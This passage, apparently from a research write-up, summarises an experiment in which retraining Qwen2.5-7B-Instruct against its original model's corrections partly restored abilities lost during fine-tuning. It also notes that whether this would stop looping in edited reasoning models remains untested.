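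Shenfeld and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test of repair. After ordinary fine-tuning had weakened the general abilities of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they trained it again by having the original model correct its responses to general prompts. This recovered some but not all of the lost ability. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has no thinking mode, so it is unknown whether the same training would stop an edited reasoning model from looping.
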